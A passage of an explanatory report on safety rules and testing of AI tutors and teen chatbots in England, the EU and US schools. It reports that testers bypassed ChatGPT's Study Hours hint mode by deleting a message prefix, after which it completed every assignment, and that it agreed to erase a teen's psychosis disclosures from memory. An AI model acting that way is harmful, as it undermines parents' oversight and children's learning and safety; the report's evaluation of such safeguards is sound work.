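| Distress | Alert staff to disclosures that suggest a child may be at risk | Also look for signs such as sudden increases in requests for help or in use at night |
| Flattery and pressure | Not covered | Avoid sycophancy, unjustified confidence and attempts to prolong use |

A supplier must have contact details for the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, before the school can start using the product. Under the standards, a tutor should also start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt.

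In the 2025 version, the department treated an AI product rather like a search engine that might show a child something harmful. The new sections cover what happens to a child who uses a harmless-looking product for a long time. The department made the changes partly "to reflect emerging risks from generative AI", according to govdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government pages. Schools were already using such products by then, and the department was late to ask suppliers to measure risks that others, including the teachers in Google's LearnLM workshops, had foreseen.

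Session length is easy to define and record. Distress and offloading are harder to define, and the department does not say how accurately a product must detect them. Its examples of offloading include clicking a button for the full solution, pasting text into an answer box and accepting a long auto-completed answer. These resemble the clicks that the old gaming detectors counted. A pupil who gets a tutor to give the answer one hint at a time might do none of these things.

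The requirement to test new versions is also harder to meet than it sounds. Many suppliers build their tutors on another company's model, and the standards make the supplier responsible for assuring safety further up the supply chain. A small supplier would need to know when the model had changed, then repeat its tests of long conversations and of its graders' accuracy.

The standards are guidance, though they refer to data protection and online safety laws that bind suppliers. Ministers still rely on the standards. Bailey (2026), in *Primary Education*, cited them when answering a question in Parliament about AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace for Education.

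The evidence of compliance is thin and comes partly from suppliers. In *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI*, 2Simple rates its own product "Aligned" and marks the sections on cognitive development, emotional development and mental health "Not applicable" because only teachers use the tool. Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the standards. The department is still working out how to explain the standards, and AIEOU, in its *Call for Submissions*, invites people to send in imagined products and conversations that show what they mean in practice. It is therefore too early to say whether the standards have changed how tutors behave or how much pupils learn.

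### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that directly addresses systems that keep learning after sale. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide who gets access to a course, evaluate what people have learned, or monitor students during exams, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

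The Act's rule on evaluating learning also covers systems that use the results to steer what a learner does next. A tutor that assesses a pupil's fractions and chooses the next exercise could therefore be high-risk, while a general chatbot that explains fractions on request probably is not. A company can argue that a system in one of the listed areas does not pose a significant risk, but it has to document its reasons. That exemption is not available if the system profiles people, according to the text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. A tutor that records each pupil's weaknesses may well be profiling them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, gives some examples to help companies decide, not a complete list.

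Three of the Act's rules bear directly on behaviour that changes after launch:

- **Planned changes.** A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, the company can avoid this by describing the expected changes, and their effect on performance, in its first assessment.
- **Post-market monitoring.** The company must actively collect and review data on how the system performs in use, and respond to what it finds, as agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains.
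- **Serious incidents.** The company must report incidents such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, with shorter limits for the gravest cases.

If a company states in advance that its tutor will use pupils' answers to adjust the difficulty of exercises within certain limits, the tutor can do so without a new assessment. If the tutor also began to give full solutions, the plan would not cover that change, but the company would have to notice it before assessing it. The rule on planned changes therefore depends on good monitoring. It is less clear how the rule applies to a tutor whose weights stay fixed while its stored notes about pupils grow.

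Incident reports are unlikely to reveal slow harm to learning, because such harm does not obviously count as a "serious incident" and it may be impossible to tell which product caused it.

Most of these duties do not yet apply to schools. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk systems in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since August 2026.

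### A test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Outsiders can test whether an alert works. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect possible suicide risk, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested these protections with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns for children's safety online. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

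In its main test of the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played one of four teenagers in crisis and spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert.

OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The institute found that only some of its accounts had been linked that long, but did not say how many. If eight had been, the lack of any alerts would suggest that the system alerts parents in fewer than about a third of such cases. If only two had been, the true share could be as high as 78%. Either way, parents needed to know about the delay, and OpenAI added it to its help page only after the institute's review.

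The institute received four alerts in its other crisis tests, which ran for weeks. Two arrived before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and two arrived after the launch, within an hour of testing on the relevant topics. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history more than on how serious a message is. This is possible, but the accounts that produced alerts had also been in use for much longer, so the linking delay could explain part of the difference.

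The institute also measured whether ChatGPT itself directed teenagers to sources of help. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the institute's prompts required such a referral. The table shows what the replies contained.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
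| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is larger, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen features may not be the cause. The institute also did not calculate how consistently its reviewers scored the replies. ChatGPT suggested a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for one. The institute's clinicians often judged the advice itself sound.

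ChatGPT also had faults in how it tracked a teenager's use. Break reminders seemed to depend on the length of a single chat, so testers who spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three-hour sessions saw none. When one tester described hearing voices and then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory. A request to compare two versions of a reply interrupted another conversation about symptoms of psychosis. OpenAI was apparently collecting product feedback from an account that appeared to belong to a child in crisis.

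*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that its own, larger data showed hotline information appearing more often for users under 18 during the period. Both results could be true, because real users ask different questions from testers. But the increase could come from ChatGPT showing more hotline information to people who don't need it, so OpenAI would also have to report how many users in crisis saw none.

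OpenAI also said that its system can take up to two weeks to recognise teenagers who register as adults. The institute's test lasted seven days, which is too short to show that the system fails, but it does show that a child who claims to be an adult can go at least a week without the full protections.

Some of the dispute is about what the product should do. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a mode that gives hints instead of answers. Testers could leave this mode by deleting a short prefix from their message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it. According to Fried, OpenAI considers this flexibility intentional and says it consulted education experts and teenagers. A parent who thinks Study Hours prevents a child from leaving this mode would still be mistaken.

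ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. This is a possible conflict of interest, though not one that would obviously favour a harsh verdict.

### Contracts with American schools

Some school districts in the United States can now add a set of ten privacy and safety principles to their existing contracts with technology companies. The American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, wrote the principles. Microsoft accepted them in September 2026, and Anthropic followed. On 2 December, Microsoft published a plain-language guide for parents on how schools use its AI tools and what controls teachers have, according to Keierleber in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*.

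The principles prohibit companies from training AI models on data from pupils or teachers, and from offering companion chatbots designed to create emotional attachment. A company must report a data breach within 72 hours. A district can end the contract and seek damages if the company breaks the terms, a power that England's guidance does not provide. But the terms protect only pupils in districts that adopt them, and by December about two dozen districts had expressed interest.

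The ban on training prevents feedback loops through retraining, but a tutor can still give in during a long conversation, and pupils can still use it to avoid work.

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a pause on AI in the city's schools, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did not adequately address AI's effects on pupils' wellbeing and learning. Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, agreed that AI can hold pupils back when schools use it casually and without teachers' oversight, but argued that it can be valuable when it helps pupils explore material in more depth. He presented the commitments as something companies should do until lawmakers act. New York had meanwhile announced a one-year pause on AI tools that pupils use in elementary and middle schools.

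### Objections to monitoring children

Monitoring can protect children from a product, but it can also intrude on their privacy. England's standards ask suppliers to summarise every pupil's level and type of engagement, including how emotional it is. The department asks suppliers to limit the intrusion by keeping as little data as possible, restricting access to authorised staff and avoiding showing teachers what pupils wrote. It also points to a privacy code under which companies should tell children clearly when someone is monitoring them. These limits are reasonable, but a label such as "high emotional engagement" can itself be sensitive, especially if it is wrong.

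An alert can also reach the wrong person. One of the teenagers in the institute's test lived with an abusive father, and the tester wrote that the father would react violently if ChatGPT contacted him. Sending an alert to a trained safeguarding lead reduces this danger, though school staff may not read it on a Saturday night. The institute wants alerts to parents to include the time and more detail about the conversation. That would make them easier to act on but would reveal more of what the child had said in confidence.

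False alarms are a problem for schools as well as chatbot companies. Suppose 1,000 pupils each have five sessions a week, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of those sessions. The safeguarding lead would receive about 50 false alerts a week and might start to skim them. If the supplier reduces false alerts by reporting only repeated or very explicit signs, it will miss more children who mention a crisis only once.

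Routine reports also take up staff time. A teacher who received figures on offloading, emotional engagement and length of use for each of 150 pupils would have 450 numbers to read. The department says that reports on prohibited content should not burden staff too much, and that engagement reports should highlight cases that cause concern. Highlighting helps only if it is accurate, so suppliers should test it with teachers before anyone relies on it.

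Even an accurate report on use may be a poor guide to how much pupils learn. A pupil who asks for a full solution and studies it carefully may learn more than one who makes a token attempt at every step. Most pupils in the Khanmigo trial would have had low offloading figures because they rarely used the tutor. Baker's group could separate harmful from harmless gaming only because it also knew how much pupils had learned.

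The English standards partly address this by asking suppliers to publish a plan for monitoring children's development, with hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. The most useful outcome measure would be a regular test taken without the tutor, like the exams in the Turkish trial. Schools already give tests, and another would not require anyone to read a child's conversations.
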